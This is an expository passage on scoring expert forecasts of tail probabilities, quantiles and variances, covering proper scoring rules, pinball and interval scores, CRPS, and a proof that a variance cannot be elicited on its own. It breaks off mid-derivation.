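# Eliciting tail probabilities, quantiles and variances from expert forecasters

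## What experts are asked for and how an answer is scored

Expert elicitation means getting numerical judgments from specialists about quantities that data do not settle, such as the losses from a flood or the deaths in a pandemic. Governments, insurers and safety engineers use these judgments to set limits, hold reserves or choose between precautions. Many of these decisions depend more on the extremes of a forecast than on its middle. They may require the chance of a very bad outcome, a level that losses will rarely exceed, or the width of the whole range. To encourage candid answers, an organiser can attach a payment or a score to them, designed so that experts do best on average by reporting what they believe. Such scores exist for the chance of crossing a stated threshold and for a quantile. No such score exists for a variance on its own, so the organiser has to ask for something else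 and compute the variance from it.

### Why a best guess is not enough

Suppose an expert believes that a yearly financial loss is 0 with probability 90%, 1 with probability 9% and 100 with probability 1%. If asked for a single figure, the expert could give the most likely loss or the median (the middle value of the distribution), which are both 0. The expert could also give the mean, which is 0.09 × 1 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.09. The 1% chance of losing 100 contributes 1.00 of that, and the loss is below the mean in 99 years out of 100.

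Real hazards can be fat-tailed, with rare extreme values large enough to dominate any average. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, 2020) gives an example in which 85% of observations fall below the mean and half fall below 13% of it. The paper measures fatness by a tail index α. For large x, the chance of exceeding x shrinks roughly like $x^{-\alpha}$, so a smaller α means a fatter tail. If α is below 1 for a loss, its mean is infinite and a forecast of the mean is useless. Earlier work by Cirillo and Taleb put pandemic deaths in that range.

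Writers on AI risk share this concern. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents (systems that act on a user's behalf), warns that rare, severe events could come to dominate the expected loss from such agents if little effort goes into controlling them. It also notes that, for the same expected loss, insurers must hold more capital when the variance is higher. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, also separates expected loss from tail loss, and permits a tail figure only where a defensible loss distribution exists.

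A "best guess" is also ambiguous. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2010) quotes the economists Engelberg, Manski and Williams, who point out that forecasters given no further guidance may report a mean, a median, a mode or some quantile. Two experts with identical beliefs about the loss above could answer 0 and 1.09.

### Five numbers from one distribution

A probability distribution assigns probabilities to the possible values of a quantity. A property (statisticians also say "functional") is a number computed from a distribution. Five properties of the yearly loss, before and after two separate changes to it:

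| Property | Original loss | Chance of 100 raised to 2%, chance of 0 lowered to 89% | Worst loss 1,000 instead of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.09 | 2.09 | 10.09 |
| Variance | 98.9 | 195.7 | 9,898.3 |
| Chance of exceeding 10 | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| 95% quantile | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 95% expected shortfall | 20.8 | 40.6 | 200.8 |

The variance is the expected squared distance from the mean. It equals the mean of the squared loss minus the square of the mean loss, here 100.09 − 1.19 = 98.9.

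A tail probability is the probability that the quantity exceeds a stated threshold. With the threshold at 10, only the loss of 100 counts.

When asked for a quantile, an expert is given a probability and reports the value that the quantity stays at or below with that probability. For example, if a loss is 0 with probability 90%, 1 with probability 9%, and larger otherwise, its 95% quantile is 1. In finance, a quantile of losses is called value at risk.

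Expected shortfall is the average loss within a stated worst fraction of outcomes. Suppose the loss is 100 in 1% of years, 1 in another 9%, and zero in the rest. The worst 5% of years then consist of the 1% with a loss of 100 and another 4% with a loss of 1, so the expected shortfall is (1 × 100 + 4 × 1)/5 = 20.8. *Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2001) addresses this case because a common shortcut fails when a single loss value has a substantial probability. *R-BED* uses that shortcut, defining shortfall as the average of all losses at or above the quantile. Here those losses cover 10% of years, twice the intended fraction, and average only 10.9. The two definitions agree for continuous distributions.

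Doubling the chance of disaster roughly doubles the variance and the shortfall but leaves the quantile unchanged. Acerbi, Nordio and Sirtori describe two portfolios with the same 5% value at risk of 100 euros in *Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management*. In one, every loss in the worst 5% of cases is exactly 100 euros; in the other, those losses start at 100 euros and have no upper limit. They point out that value at risk is the *smallest* loss in the worst 5% of cases, though people often describe it as the largest. A firm that sells protection against an event with a probability below 5% can have a negative value at risk, which means a gain.

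A tail probability has a different gap, visible in the last column: the worst loss grows tenfold and the chance of exceeding 10 remains 1%. Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, argues that psychologists and forecasters routinely treat the probability of an event as a stand-in for the harm it does. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, put the difference in one line. Write $P_x$ for the chance that the loss exceeds $x$. The part of the expected loss that comes from losses above a threshold $K$ is

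$$K P_K + \int_K^\infty P_x \, dx .$$

At a threshold of 10, the first term is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. The integral adds 90 × 0.01 = 0.9, because the chance of exceeding any level between 10 and 100 is still 1%. The total is 1, so multiplying the threshold by the probability of exceeding it would count only a tenth of the expected harm.

The 2023 paper replied to *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022), which defended forecasting tournaments, competitions in which people give probabilities for world events and organisers score them as the outcomes become known. Tetlock and his co-authors agree that tail work calls for full distributions and suitable scores. They object that no government can prepare for every conceivable threat, so its priorities rest on probability judgments whether it admits this or not. They ask what a prudent president would have done in late 2019 if the stated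 chance of a pandemic had moved from 1% to 10%. Taleb and colleagues respond with a smaller change, asking whether moving the estimate of a South China Sea conflict from 15% to 17% would change any decision. Both examples still require a probability, and the formula shows that the size of the loss is needed too. *Dark Speculation* (2025), on catastrophic risk from advanced AI, accordingly models the frequency of events and the size of each loss separately. In the yearly example, a loss occurs in 10% of years, and when one occurs, it has a 10% chance of being 100.

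### Scores, and when honesty minimises them

A score is a number the organiser computes from the expert's answer and the outcome. Gneiting treats it as a penalty, so smaller is better. Payment schemes use the opposite sign, which makes no substantive difference. Below, $Y$ is the outcome, $F$ is the distribution the expert believes, and $\mathbb{E}_F$ is an expectation under $F$.

A scoring rule applies to a whole reported distribution. It is *proper* if an expert who believes $F$ cannot expect a smaller penalty by reporting some other distribution $G$:

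$$\mathbb{E}_F\, S(F,Y) \le \mathbb{E}_F\, S(G,Y) \quad \text{for all } F, G.$$

It is strictly proper if only the honest report does this well.

A scoring function applies to a single reported number $x$. It is *consistent* for a property $T$ if the true value of the property gives the smallest expected penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}_F\, S(T(F),Y) \le \mathbb{E}_F\, S(x,Y) \quad \text{for all } F, x.$$

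A property is *elicitable* if some scoring function makes its true value the only best report:

$$\mathbb{E}_F\, S(T(F),Y) < \mathbb{E}_F\, S(x,Y) \quad \text{for all } F \text{ and all } x \ne T(F).$$

Some distributions have an interval of values that qualify as the median, for example, and any value in that interval counts as true. The word "elicitable" comes from Lambert, Pennock and Shoham in 2008, though Osband had the idea in unpublished work in 1985.

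All three definitions assume that the expert cares only about minimising the expected penalty. The choice of score then determines which number the expert reports. For the yearly loss, the expected penalty under squared error, $(x-Y)^2$, is 98.9 for reporting the mean of 1.09 and 100.1 for reporting 0, so the expert prefers the mean. Under absolute error, $|x-Y|$, it is 1.98 for the mean and 1.09 for 0, so an organiser who wants the mean but announces absolute error will get 0.

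Gneiting simulated what happens when forecasts are scored with a measure that doesn't match the quantity requested. One forecaster knew the process generating a volatile asset price and reported its true mean each day. An "optimist" always said 5 and a "pessimist" always said 0.05. Over 100,000 forecasts, the informed forecaster had by far the lowest average squared error, at 5.07 against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. But the pessimist had a slightly lower absolute error than the informed forecaster (0.96 against 0.97), and the optimist had a lower relative error, which divides the miss by the forecast (0.87 against 0.97). The informed forecaster did worse on these two measures only because neither is consistent for the mean.

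### Linear and non-linear properties

A property is linear if it equals the expectation of a fixed function of the outcome, $T(F) = \mathbb{E}_F[g(Y)]$. Its value for a mixture of two distributions is then the weighted average of its values for each, using the mixture weights. The mean is linear, with $g(y) = y$.

A tail probability is linear too. Its function $g$ is 1 when the loss exceeds the threshold and 0 when it does not, so its expectation is the probability of exceeding the threshold. People commonly believe that a tail probability is not linear because $g$ jumps at the threshold and because, on a bell curve, the chance of exceeding a fixed level does not rise in proportion to the mean or the spread. Neither fact affects linearity here, which concerns how the property responds to the probabilities themselves.

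Suppose a fair coin toss decides which distribution the loss follows. Heads gives the original distribution, and tails gives one in which 100 has a 6% chance, 1 still has 9% and 0 has 85%. The chance of a loss above 10 is 1% after heads and 6% after tails, and before the toss it is 3.5%, exactly the average. The other measures differ from their averages. The 95% quantile is 1 after heads and 100 after tails, an average of 50.5, but before the toss it is 1. The variance is 98.9 after heads and 563.0 after tails, an average of 331.0, but before the toss it is 337.2. Expected shortfall averages 60.4 across the two outcomes, but before the toss it is 70.3.

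According to *Information Aggregation in Exponential Family Markets* (2014), no function fixed in advance can have the variance as its expectation, because the variance is defined using the mean, which is not known when the function is chosen.

Linear properties, which are expectations of some function $g(Y)$ of the outcome, are easy to score. *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (2019) gives the general method, squared error between the report and $g(Y)$. Some non-linear properties are also elicitable, meaning that a suitable score exists, but others are not. *An Axiomatic Study of Scoring Rule Markets* (2017) lists medians and other quantiles as elicitable and gives the variance as the classic exception. Gneiting proved that expected shortfall is not elicitable either, which is awkward because it reveals much more about the tail than a quantile does.

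### Three things called the variance of a forecast

Discussions of expert forecasts use "variance" in three different senses, and an expert's answer about one does not answer a question about another.

The *spread of the quantity*, 98.9 in the table, measures how much the loss varies from year to year under the expert's distribution. An expert can be certain of that distribution and still report a large spread.

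*Doubt about one's own probability.* An expert may say 1% for the loss of 100 and add that the right figure could be 0.5% or 3%. Taleb and colleagues represent this second-order uncertainty by treating the probability as random, with a Beta distribution, a flexible family on the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters $a$ and $b$. Its mean is $a/(a+b)$ and its variance is $ab/[(a+b)^2(a+b+1)]$. For an expert with $a = 1$ and $b = 99$, the mean is 1% and the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is about 1 percentage point. For a second expert with $a = 10$ and $b = 990$, the mean is the same but the standard deviation is about 0.3 points. If any change in the chance of 100 comes with an equal and opposite change in the chance of 0, both experts hold the same distribution for next year's loss, with the same spread of 98.9. We cannot tell from next year's loss alone which expert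 had more doubt, so scores meant to draw out such doubt need a different set-up.

*Disagreement between experts.* The scatter of a panel's answers describes the panel and is not a measure of risk. Two experts can agree perfectly on 1% when the loss still has a spread of 98.9. Experts who say 0% and 2% disagree, though each may feel no doubt. Experts who believe the same thing can also give different answers because of the question alone, as with the answers of 0 and 1.09.

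### Kinds of evidence

Mathematical results show which scores can work for an expert who minimises the expected penalty. These results hold for any subject, and one counterexample is enough to rule out a score. Experiments are needed to find out whether real people respond to scores in that way, or have anything like a full distribution in their heads. Researchers can measure how much the format affects the answers by asking different groups the same question in different formats.

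Organisers of expert panels can test calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, more directly by including seed questions, whose answers they know or will soon know. A good record on these questions does not by itself show that an expert is well calibrated on one-in-a-hundred events. Tournament results have the same limit. Tetlock and colleagues defend a record based on events that the question writers judged 10% to 90% likely, and they expect the gains from their methods to fall toward zero as events become rarer.

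Surveys on AI risk record specialists' answers and how widely they differ. For the most serious questions, the outcome will not be known in time to score those answers. Risk models that use expert estimates as inputs can show which estimates most affect the final loss figure, but errors in the estimates carry through to that figure.

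## Scoring tail probabilities and quantiles

### A fixed threshold gives a yes/no question

Once the year is over, let $o$ be 1 if the loss exceeded 10 and 0 if it did not. The expert's tail probability is the expected value of $o$, so the organiser can score it like a forecast of rain.

Most organisers use one of two scores, both strictly proper. The Brier score, from 1950, is the squared difference between the reported probability $p$ and the outcome $o$, $(p-o)^2$. The logarithmic score, from 1952, is $-\ln p$ if the event happens and $-\ln(1-p)$ if it does not.

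Suppose the expert believes that the probability is $q$. The expected Brier penalty for reporting $p$ is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2 .$$

The report affects only the term $(p-q)^2$, which is zero at $p=q$ and positive everywhere else. For the logarithmic score the expected penalty is $-q\ln p-(1-q)\ln(1-p)$. Its slope as $p$ increases is

$$\frac{p-q}{p(1-p)} ,$$

which is negative while $p$ is below $q$ and positive once $p$ is above it. The penalty is therefore lowest at $p=q$.

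A reasonable-looking score can fail this test. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) examined the parimutuel gambling score, which organisers of earthquake forecasting experiments had used to rank models. Each forecaster stakes $p$ on an earthquake and $1-p$ on its absence, and the forecasters share the pool in proportion to their stakes on what happened. Suppose the true chance is 0.1% and the only opponent reports 0.4%. A forecaster who reports 0.1% expects to gain 0.0009, while one who reports 0 expects to gain 0.0010. The best report depends on what the opponent reports, and here it is 0 even though an earthquake is possible.

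### How much a tenfold error costs

Take an event with a true chance of 1%. One forecaster says 1% and a rival says 0.1%. The table gives the rival's extra penalty on each question:

| | Brier | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| If the event happens | 0.0179 | 2.303 |
| If it does not | −0.000099 | −0.00905 |
| On average | 0.000081 | 0.0141 |
| Standard deviation | 0.00179 | 0.230 |
| Questions until the average gap equals two standard errors | about 2,000 | about 1,100 |

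The last row follows from formulas that Serafini and colleagues give for the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of a score difference. With $n$ independent questions, the standard error is $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, so the expected gap $\mu$ equals two standard errors at $n = (2\sigma/\mu)^2$. At that sample size, the observed gap will exceed two standard errors only about half the time. Independence is a strong assumption, because a hundred questions about the same financial crisis may provide little more information than one.

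If an organiser pays 1,000 euros minus 1,000 times the Brier penalty, an expert who believes the probability is 1% but reports 0.1% loses about 8 cents on average compared with reporting 1%. Honest reporting still gives the highest expected payment, but the scheme pays almost nothing for the effort of telling 1% from 0.1%.

Serafini and colleagues show that when forecasts stay constant, the score difference depends only on the number of events. In 1,000 questions, the expected number of events here is 10. The 1% forecast gets the better Brier score if at least 6 events occur, and the better logarithmic score if at least 4 occur. The chance of fewer than 6 events is about 6.6%, and the chance of fewer than 4 is about 1%, which is why the logarithmic score needs fewer questions. With 100 questions, there is a 37% chance that no event occurs, in which case the rival forecast gets the better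 score under both rules.

Rarer events need more questions. Serafini and colleagues compare forecasts of a 1 in 1,000 and a 1 in 3,000 chance of an earthquake in each of 10,000 map cells, using 95% confidence intervals. More than 12 earthquakes would decide the comparison for the higher forecast under either score, and fewer than 2 would decide it for the lower. If the higher forecast is correct, the expected count is 10, so the comparison will usually remain undecided. A chance of 1 in 1,000 is realistic in earthquake forecasting because it is close to the estimate for a large earthquake near L'Aquila, Italy, in the days before one struck the city.

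A low Brier score on rare events is also poor evidence of skill. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) points out that a perfect forecast's expected score depends on the true probability. By the formula above, that score is $q(1-q)$, which is 0.25 for a fair coin and 0.0099 for a 1% event. Someone who always forecasts 0 for 1% events will average 0.01. Organisers should therefore compare forecasters on the same questions and ignore the absolute scores.

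### Which score suits rare events

Jewson (2004), in *The problem with the Brier score*, argues that meteorologists should stop using it. In his example, an event has a true probability of 0.1, and two forecasts put it at 0 and 0.25. The forecast of 0 gets the better expected Brier score because it is off by 0.10, while the other is off by 0.15. Jewson regards this as a disaster, since the forecast of 0 rules out something that happens a tenth of the time. The ranking is the same for a true probability of 0.001 and forecasts of 0 and 0.0025. Serafini and colleagues note that when the true probability is below one half, a forecast of 0 has a smaller expected Brier penalty than any forecast more than twice the true probability.

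This is consistent with the Brier score being proper. Properness guarantees that the true probability gets the best expected score, but both of Jewson's forecasts are wrong, and two proper scores can rank wrong forecasts in opposite orders. The logarithmic score reverses the Brier score's ranking here because it gives the forecast of 0 an infinite expected penalty.

Supporters of the logarithmic score see that as a strength. *Probabilistic forecasts of extreme heatwaves* (2022) prefers it for rare events because it is more sensitive to small probabilities. The score is also easy to interpret. According to *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018), the total score over a series of independent questions ranks forecasters by the joint probability they gave to everything that happened.

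The objection to the logarithmic score is that one outcome can decide a forecaster's overall result. Serafini and colleagues report this complaint about likelihood-based tests of earthquake forecasts, which use the same logarithm. If an event happens after a forecaster gave it one chance in a million, the penalty is 13.8. A forecaster who correctly says 1% expects a penalty of 0.056 per question, so that single penalty equals the expected total from about 250 such questions. If the forecaster reported exactly 0, the penalty is infinite, and no later success can bring the average back down. An organiser also cannot turn unlimited penalties into payments. The organiser can refuse reports below a floor such as 0.1%, but then an expert who believes the probability is 0.01% cannot report that belief.

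The dispute is easier to judge when the forecast informs a decision, such as whether to take a precaution that costs a fraction $c$ of the loss it would prevent. Taking the precaution makes sense if the probability of the loss is above $c$. An unnecessary precaution wastes $c$, and a missed one costs $1-c$ more than acting. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) describes how proper scores for yes/no forecasts are weighted sums of these costs over all values of $c$. The scores differ only in the weights. According to *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2004), the Brier score weights every $c$ equally, and the logarithmic score uses $1/[c(1-c)]$, which grows without limit near 0 and 1.

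Forecasts of 0.1% and 1% lead to different decisions only when $c$ lies between them. The Brier score gives that range the same weight as the range from 10% to 10.9%, while the logarithmic score gives it the same weight as the range from 10% to about 53%. An organiser with cheap precautions against severe losses therefore has good reason to use the logarithmic score, or to design a proper score with heavy but finite weight on low values of $c$. Serafini and colleagues give similar advice for alarm systems, where a forecast wrongly close to zero may put lives at risk. If every available precaution costs at least 5% of the loss, the difference between 0.1% and 1% doesn't affect any decision, so the Brier score's low weight on that range does no harm.

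An organiser who doesn't know which decisions the forecasts will inform can plot each forecaster's average cost against $c$. Ehm and colleagues call this plot a Murphy diagram. A forecaster who does at least as well as another at every $c$ also does at least as well under every proper score. If their curves cross, the ranking depends on how the score weights the values of $c$.

### Why the pinball loss rewards the true quantile

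A quantile question fixes the probability and asks for the value. The usual penalty is the pinball loss. For a quantile at level $\tau$, a report $x$ and an outcome $y$, it is

$$S_\tau(x,y)=\begin{cases}(1-\tau)(x-y) & \text{if } y\le x,\\ \tau(y-x) & \text{if } y>x.\end{cases}$$

For a 95% quantile, the penalty is 0.05 for each unit the report is above the outcome and 0.95 for each unit it is below.

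Now let the expert raise the report by a small amount $h$. If the outcome is at or below the report, which has probability $F(x)$, the penalty rises by $(1-\tau)h$. If the outcome is above it, the penalty falls by $\tau h$. The expected change is

$$h\,[(1-\tau)F(x) - \tau(1-F(x))] = h\,[F(x)-\tau] .$$

Raising the report improves the expected score as long as the probability that the outcome is at or below it is less than $\tau$, and lowering the report improves the score once that probability exceeds $\tau$. The best report is therefore the $\tau$ quantile.

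The yearly loss from the previous section is 0 with probability 90%, 1 with probability 9% and 100 with probability 1%. If an expert aiming for the 95% quantile reports a number between 0 and 1, the loss has a 90% chance of being at or below it, so the expert should report a higher number. Between 1 and 100 that chance is 99%, so the expert should report a lower one. The expected penalty is 1.036 for reporting 0, 0.986 for reporting 1 and 1.026 for reporting 2.

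### All the scores that work for means and quantiles

Squared error and the pinball loss are each one member of a large family. Gneiting sets out both families, building on earlier theorems by Savage for means and by Thomson and Saerens for quantiles. Under mild smoothness conditions, the scoring functions that are consistent for the mean are exactly those built from a convex function $\phi$ (one whose graph never curves downwards) in this way:

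$$S(x,y)=\phi(y)-\big[\phi(x)+\phi'(x)(y-x)\big] .$$

The bracket is the height at $y$ of the tangent to $\phi$ at $x$, so the penalty is the gap at $y$ between the curve and that tangent. Choosing $\phi(t)=t^2$ gives squared error. A tail probability is the mean of a variable that is either 0 or 1, so its scores belong to this family too. For tail probabilities, $\phi(t)=t^2$ gives the Brier score and $\phi(t)=t\ln t+(1-t)\ln(1-t)$ gives the logarithmic score.

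For a quantile at level $\tau$, the consistent functions are those of the form

$$S(x,y)=(\mathbf{1}\{y\le x\}-\tau)\,(g(x)-g(y)),$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise, and $g$ never decreases. With $g(t)=t$ this is the pinball loss. For the true quantile to be the only best report, $g$ must increase strictly and the expected value of $g(Y)$ must be finite.

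The finiteness condition matters for fat-tailed losses. If a loss has an infinite mean, every report has an infinite expected pinball loss, so the expert has no reason to prefer one report over another. The logarithm of such a loss usually still has a finite mean, so using $g(t)=\ln t$ for positive losses restores the incentive to report honestly. The penalty then depends on the ratio between report and outcome. An organiser can therefore reward accurate quantile forecasts even when a forecast of the mean is useless.

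### Fixing the value or fixing the probability

Questions about tail probabilities and quantiles overlap. If an expert's distribution has no jumps or gaps, "the 95% quantile is above 10" and "the chance of exceeding 10 is more than 5%" express the same belief. Ehm and colleagues show that the simplest scores for quantiles and for yes/no forecasts match exactly in this way. The question format still affects which errors the organiser will detect soonest.

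Suppose a loss exceeds any value $x \ge 1$ with probability $1/x^2$. The chance of exceeding 10 is 1%, so 10 is the 99% quantile. A rival forecaster thinks each of these chances is a tenth as large, and so gives a 0.1% chance of exceeding 10. It again takes about 2,000 independent questions for the rival's Brier score to differ from a correct forecaster's by two standard errors. If the questions ask for the 99% quantile instead, the rival answers 3.2, which losses exceed 10% of the time rather than the 1% the rival expects. The same gap in pinball loss takes only about 160 questions.

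The advantage reverses if the rival overstates the chances beyond 10 tenfold. That rival gives a 10% chance of exceeding 10, and it takes roughly 20 questions to detect the error with the Brier score. The rival's 99% quantile is 32, and detecting that error with the pinball loss takes about 170 questions. An organiser who mainly fears understated risk, where the pinball loss has the advantage, therefore has a reason to ask for a quantile.

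The formats also differ in how much the payment can vary. A Brier penalty never exceeds 1. In the yearly loss example, reporting the correct 95% quantile of 1 incurs a penalty of 0 or 0.05 in 99 years out of 100, and 94.05 in the remaining one. If the worst loss were 1,000, the penalty in that year would be 949.05, although the correct report would still be 1. The expert therefore bears a large financial risk that depends on losses far above the quantile. A function $g$ that levels off at high values reduces this risk but also weakens the incentive to report accurately at those values.

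This comparison covers incentives only, and experiments have to show which format people find easier.

### Which intervals an organiser can score

Experts often give a range instead of a single quantile. A 90% *equal-tailed interval* runs from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile, so the organiser can add two pinball losses. After rescaling, this gives Winkler's interval score. For an interval from $a$ to $b$ that should leave out a total probability $\delta$, it is

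$$(b-a)+\frac{2}{\delta}\,(a-y)\,\mathbf{1}\{y<a\}+\frac{2}{\delta}\,(y-b)\,\mathbf{1}\{y>b\}.$$

The expert's penalty is the width of the interval plus, if the outcome falls outside, $2/\delta$ times its distance from the nearer end. For a 90% interval, $2/\delta$ is 20. An interval from 2 to 10 therefore gives a penalty of 8 if the outcome is 9, and 8 + 20 × 3 = 68 if the outcome is 13. Raising the upper end by one unit adds 1 to the penalty for width but reduces the penalty for missing by 20 if the outcome is at least one unit above the old upper end. The expert should therefore stop raising it when the chance of exceeding it is 5%.

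Judging interval forecasts only by their coverage and width can mislead. Gneiting and Raftery simulated 100,000 forecasts of a process whose volatility changes over time. Intervals built from the true quantiles covered 95.01% of outcomes with an average width of 4.00. A competing method covered 94.98% with an average width of 3.79, but its intervals were narrower on average because it shrank them to a single point when uncertainty was greatest. On a scaled version of the interval score, its average penalty was 0.52, compared with 0.48 for the true quantiles.

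Other definitions of an interval are harder to reward. Brehmer and Gneiting (2020), in *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, obtain these results:

| What the organiser asks for | Can a score make the true answer best? |
|---|---|
| The range between two stated quantiles | Yes, with many possible scores |
| The range of a stated length most likely to contain the outcome | Yes, with essentially one score: a fixed penalty for a miss |
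| Any range that contains the outcome with 90% probability | No |
| The shortest range that contains the outcome with 90% probability | No, for broad classes of distributions |

The request for "any 90% range" is probably the most common in ordinary speech, but no score suits it. A suitable score would give every correct range the same expected penalty and every wrong range a larger one. Suppose a fair coin toss determines which of two distributions applies. The range from 0 to 10 holds exactly 90% under both, while the range from 5 to 20 holds 95% after heads and 85% after tails. After the toss, 5 to 20 is wrong either way, so its expected penalty must be larger than that of 0 to 10. Before the toss, it holds exactly 90%, so the two ranges should have equal expected penalties. But a range's expected penalty before the toss is the average of its expected penalties after heads and after tails,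 so 5 to 20 must still have the larger one.

The shortest range has no suitable score in general because it can jump. If 90% of the probability is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the rest from 2 to 5, the shortest 90% range is 0 to 1. Mixing in a tiny chance of a second distribution, which spreads 90% of its probability from 0 to 2, makes the shortest range jump to 0 to 2. Expected penalties change only gradually as the mixture changes, so a score that makes 0 to 1 the single best answer before mixing cannot make 0 to 2 the best answer once an arbitrarily small amount is mixed in. Brehmer and Gneiting leave open whether a suitable score exists for some smoother classes, such as mixtures of bell curves.

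The shortest and equal-tailed ranges coincide for a symmetric distribution with a single peak, but they can differ a great deal for skewed losses. If small losses are always more likely than larger ones, the shortest 90% range starts at 0 and ends at the 90% quantile, rather than the 95% quantile, where the equal-tailed range ends. An organiser who wants the 95% quantile should therefore name it in the question. Recent forecasting competitions, including M4, M5 and the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, have used versions of the Winkler score for equal-tailed ranges.

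Even then, intervals can mislead when outcomes are discrete. The equal-tailed 90% interval for the yearly loss runs from 0 to 1, which covers 99% of years but doesn't show that a loss of 100 is possible.

### From many questions to a whole distribution

An organiser who asks about several thresholds can add the Brier scores. An expert who minimises the total will answer every question honestly, because each answer affects only its own penalty. Extending this to every possible threshold $z$ gives the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

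$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(z)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le z\}\big)^2\,dz .$$

Here $F(z)$ is the reported probability that the quantity is at most $z$. The score equals twice the integral of the pinball loss over all levels $\tau$ from 0 to 1, so asking for every quantile gives the same score. It is proper for all distributions, and Gneiting and Raftery show that it is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean.

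For a whole distribution, the logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the reported probability density at the outcome, so it depends only on the density at that point. Gneiting and Raftery report that the statistician Bernardo argued that only the probability placed close to the true value should count, whereas some atmospheric scientists had already argued that a forecast should earn credit for probability placed near the outcome, even if it misses. The CRPS gives such credit, and it also works when single values have substantial probability, such as no rain in a day or no loss in a year. For a single-value forecast, it reduces to absolute error.

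For catastrophic losses, the CRPS has the same weakness as the Brier score. In the yearly example, an expert who reports the true distribution has an expected CRPS of 1.07. A second expert who lowers the chance of 100 from 1% to 0.1%, and adds the difference to the chance of 0, has an expected CRPS only 0.0081 higher, an increase of less than 1%. This increase is the Brier score's extra penalty of 0.000081, accumulated over every threshold from 0 to 100. A weighted CRPS can emphasize high thresholds, but the extra penalty at each of them still comes from the squared difference between two small probabilities.

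## Why a variance cannot be scored alone

An organiser who wants a measure of spread without asking for a whole distribution cannot just ask each expert for a variance and pay for accuracy, as one can with a tail probability or a quantile. Whatever score the organiser picks, some expert will expect to do at least as well by reporting a number other than their true variance. The short proof depends on what happens when two distributions are mixed.

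### The level-set condition

A level set consists of all the distributions that share one value of a property. For example, all distributions with a mean of 5 form a level set of the mean. Osband proved in 1985 that if a property is elicitable, any mixture of two distributions from the same level set is also in that set. Lambert, Pennock and Shoham gave the same condition in 2008.

Ziegel (2013), in *Coherence and elicitability*, sets out the argument in a few lines. Suppose a score $S$ makes the true value of the property the only best report, and suppose the distributions $F_0$ and $F_1$ share the value $t$. Let $F^*$ be the mixture that follows $F_0$ with probability $p$ and $F_1$ otherwise. For any report $x$, the expected penalty under the mixture is an average:

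$$\mathbb{E}_{F^*}S(x,Y)=p\,\mathbb{E}_{F_0}S(x,Y)+(1-p)\,\mathbb{E}_{F_1}S(x,Y).$$

Reporting $t$ minimises both terms on the right, and any other report makes both larger. Therefore $t$ is also the only best report under $F^*$, so it must be the value of the property there.

The variance fails this test even when the outcome can only be 0 or 1. An expert who is certain of 0 should report a variance of 0, and so should an expert who is certain of 1. An even mixture of their beliefs gives each outcome probability 1/2, so its variance is 1/4. A working score would have to penalize a report of 0 less than a report of 1/4, whether the outcome is 0 or 1. An expert who holds the mixed belief would then expect a smaller penalty for reporting 0 than for correctly reporting 1/4.

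For two distributions with means $\mu_0,\mu_1$ and variances $\sigma_0^2,\sigma_1^2$, the variance of the mixture is

$$p\,\sigma_0^2+(1-p)\,\sigma_1^2+p(1-p)(\mu_0-\mu_1)^2 .$$

The last term causes the failure, and it disappears only if the means agree. If the organiser and the expert both knew the mean $\mu$, the variance would be the expectation of $(Y-\mu)^2$, and the organiser could score it by squared error like any other linear property.

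Limiting experts to familiar distributions doesn't usually help. Suppose every expert's belief is a normal distribution, with any mean and any variance. If we mix normal distributions that have variance 1, and their means follow a normal distribution with variance 3, the mixture is normal with variance 4. By the same averaging argument, a score that made 1 the only best report for each component would also make 1 the only best report for the mixture, although the correct report is 4. A restriction does help when the variance can be calculated from a single elicitable number. For a yes/no event with probability $q$, the variance is $q(1-q)$, so the organiser can ask for $q$ and calculate the variance from it.

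### The mode passes the test but still has no score

The level-set condition is necessary for elicitability but not sufficient. The mode, or most likely value, is the known exception. If two densities both peak at 3, so does every mixture of them, but *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties* (Frongillo and Kash, 2018) lists the mode as not elicitable when experts may hold a sufficiently rich range of continuous distributions.

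Suppose an expert's density peaks at 3, and we move a tiny amount of probability into a spike at 7. If the spike is narrow enough, the mode jumps to 7, however little probability the spike holds. If penalties are bounded near 7, such a small change hardly affects any expected penalty. So if reporting 3 had a strictly lower expected penalty than reporting 7 before the change, it still will afterwards.

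According to *Elicitability and identifiability of tail risk measures* (Fissler, Liu and colleagues, 2024), Steinwart and co-authors showed in 2014 that the level-set condition is also sufficient for single-number properties under extra regularity conditions. One of these is that the property changes continuously, which the mode does not. The mode can still be scored when there is a finite list of possible outcomes. For example, an organiser who asks which of five causes is the most likely can apply a fixed penalty for naming the wrong one.

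### A tempting repair that fails

Since the variance is easy to score once the mean is known, an organiser might ask for both. The expert reports a mean $m$ and a variance $v$, and pays

$$(m-y)^2+\big(v-(y-m)^2\big)^2 .$$

The expert's choice of $m$ also sets the target for $v$, even though the first term looks right for the mean and the second for the variance.

Take a yes/no event with probability $q$. For any fixed $m$, the best $v$ is the expected squared distance from $m$, which is $q(1-q)+(m-q)^2$. The expected second penalty is then the variance of that squared distance. The distance squared is $(1-m)^2$ if the event happens and $m^2$ if it does not. These two values differ by $1-2m$, so their variance is $q(1-q)(1-2m)^2$. The expected total is

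$$q(1-q)+(m-q)^2+q(1-q)(1-2m)^2 .$$

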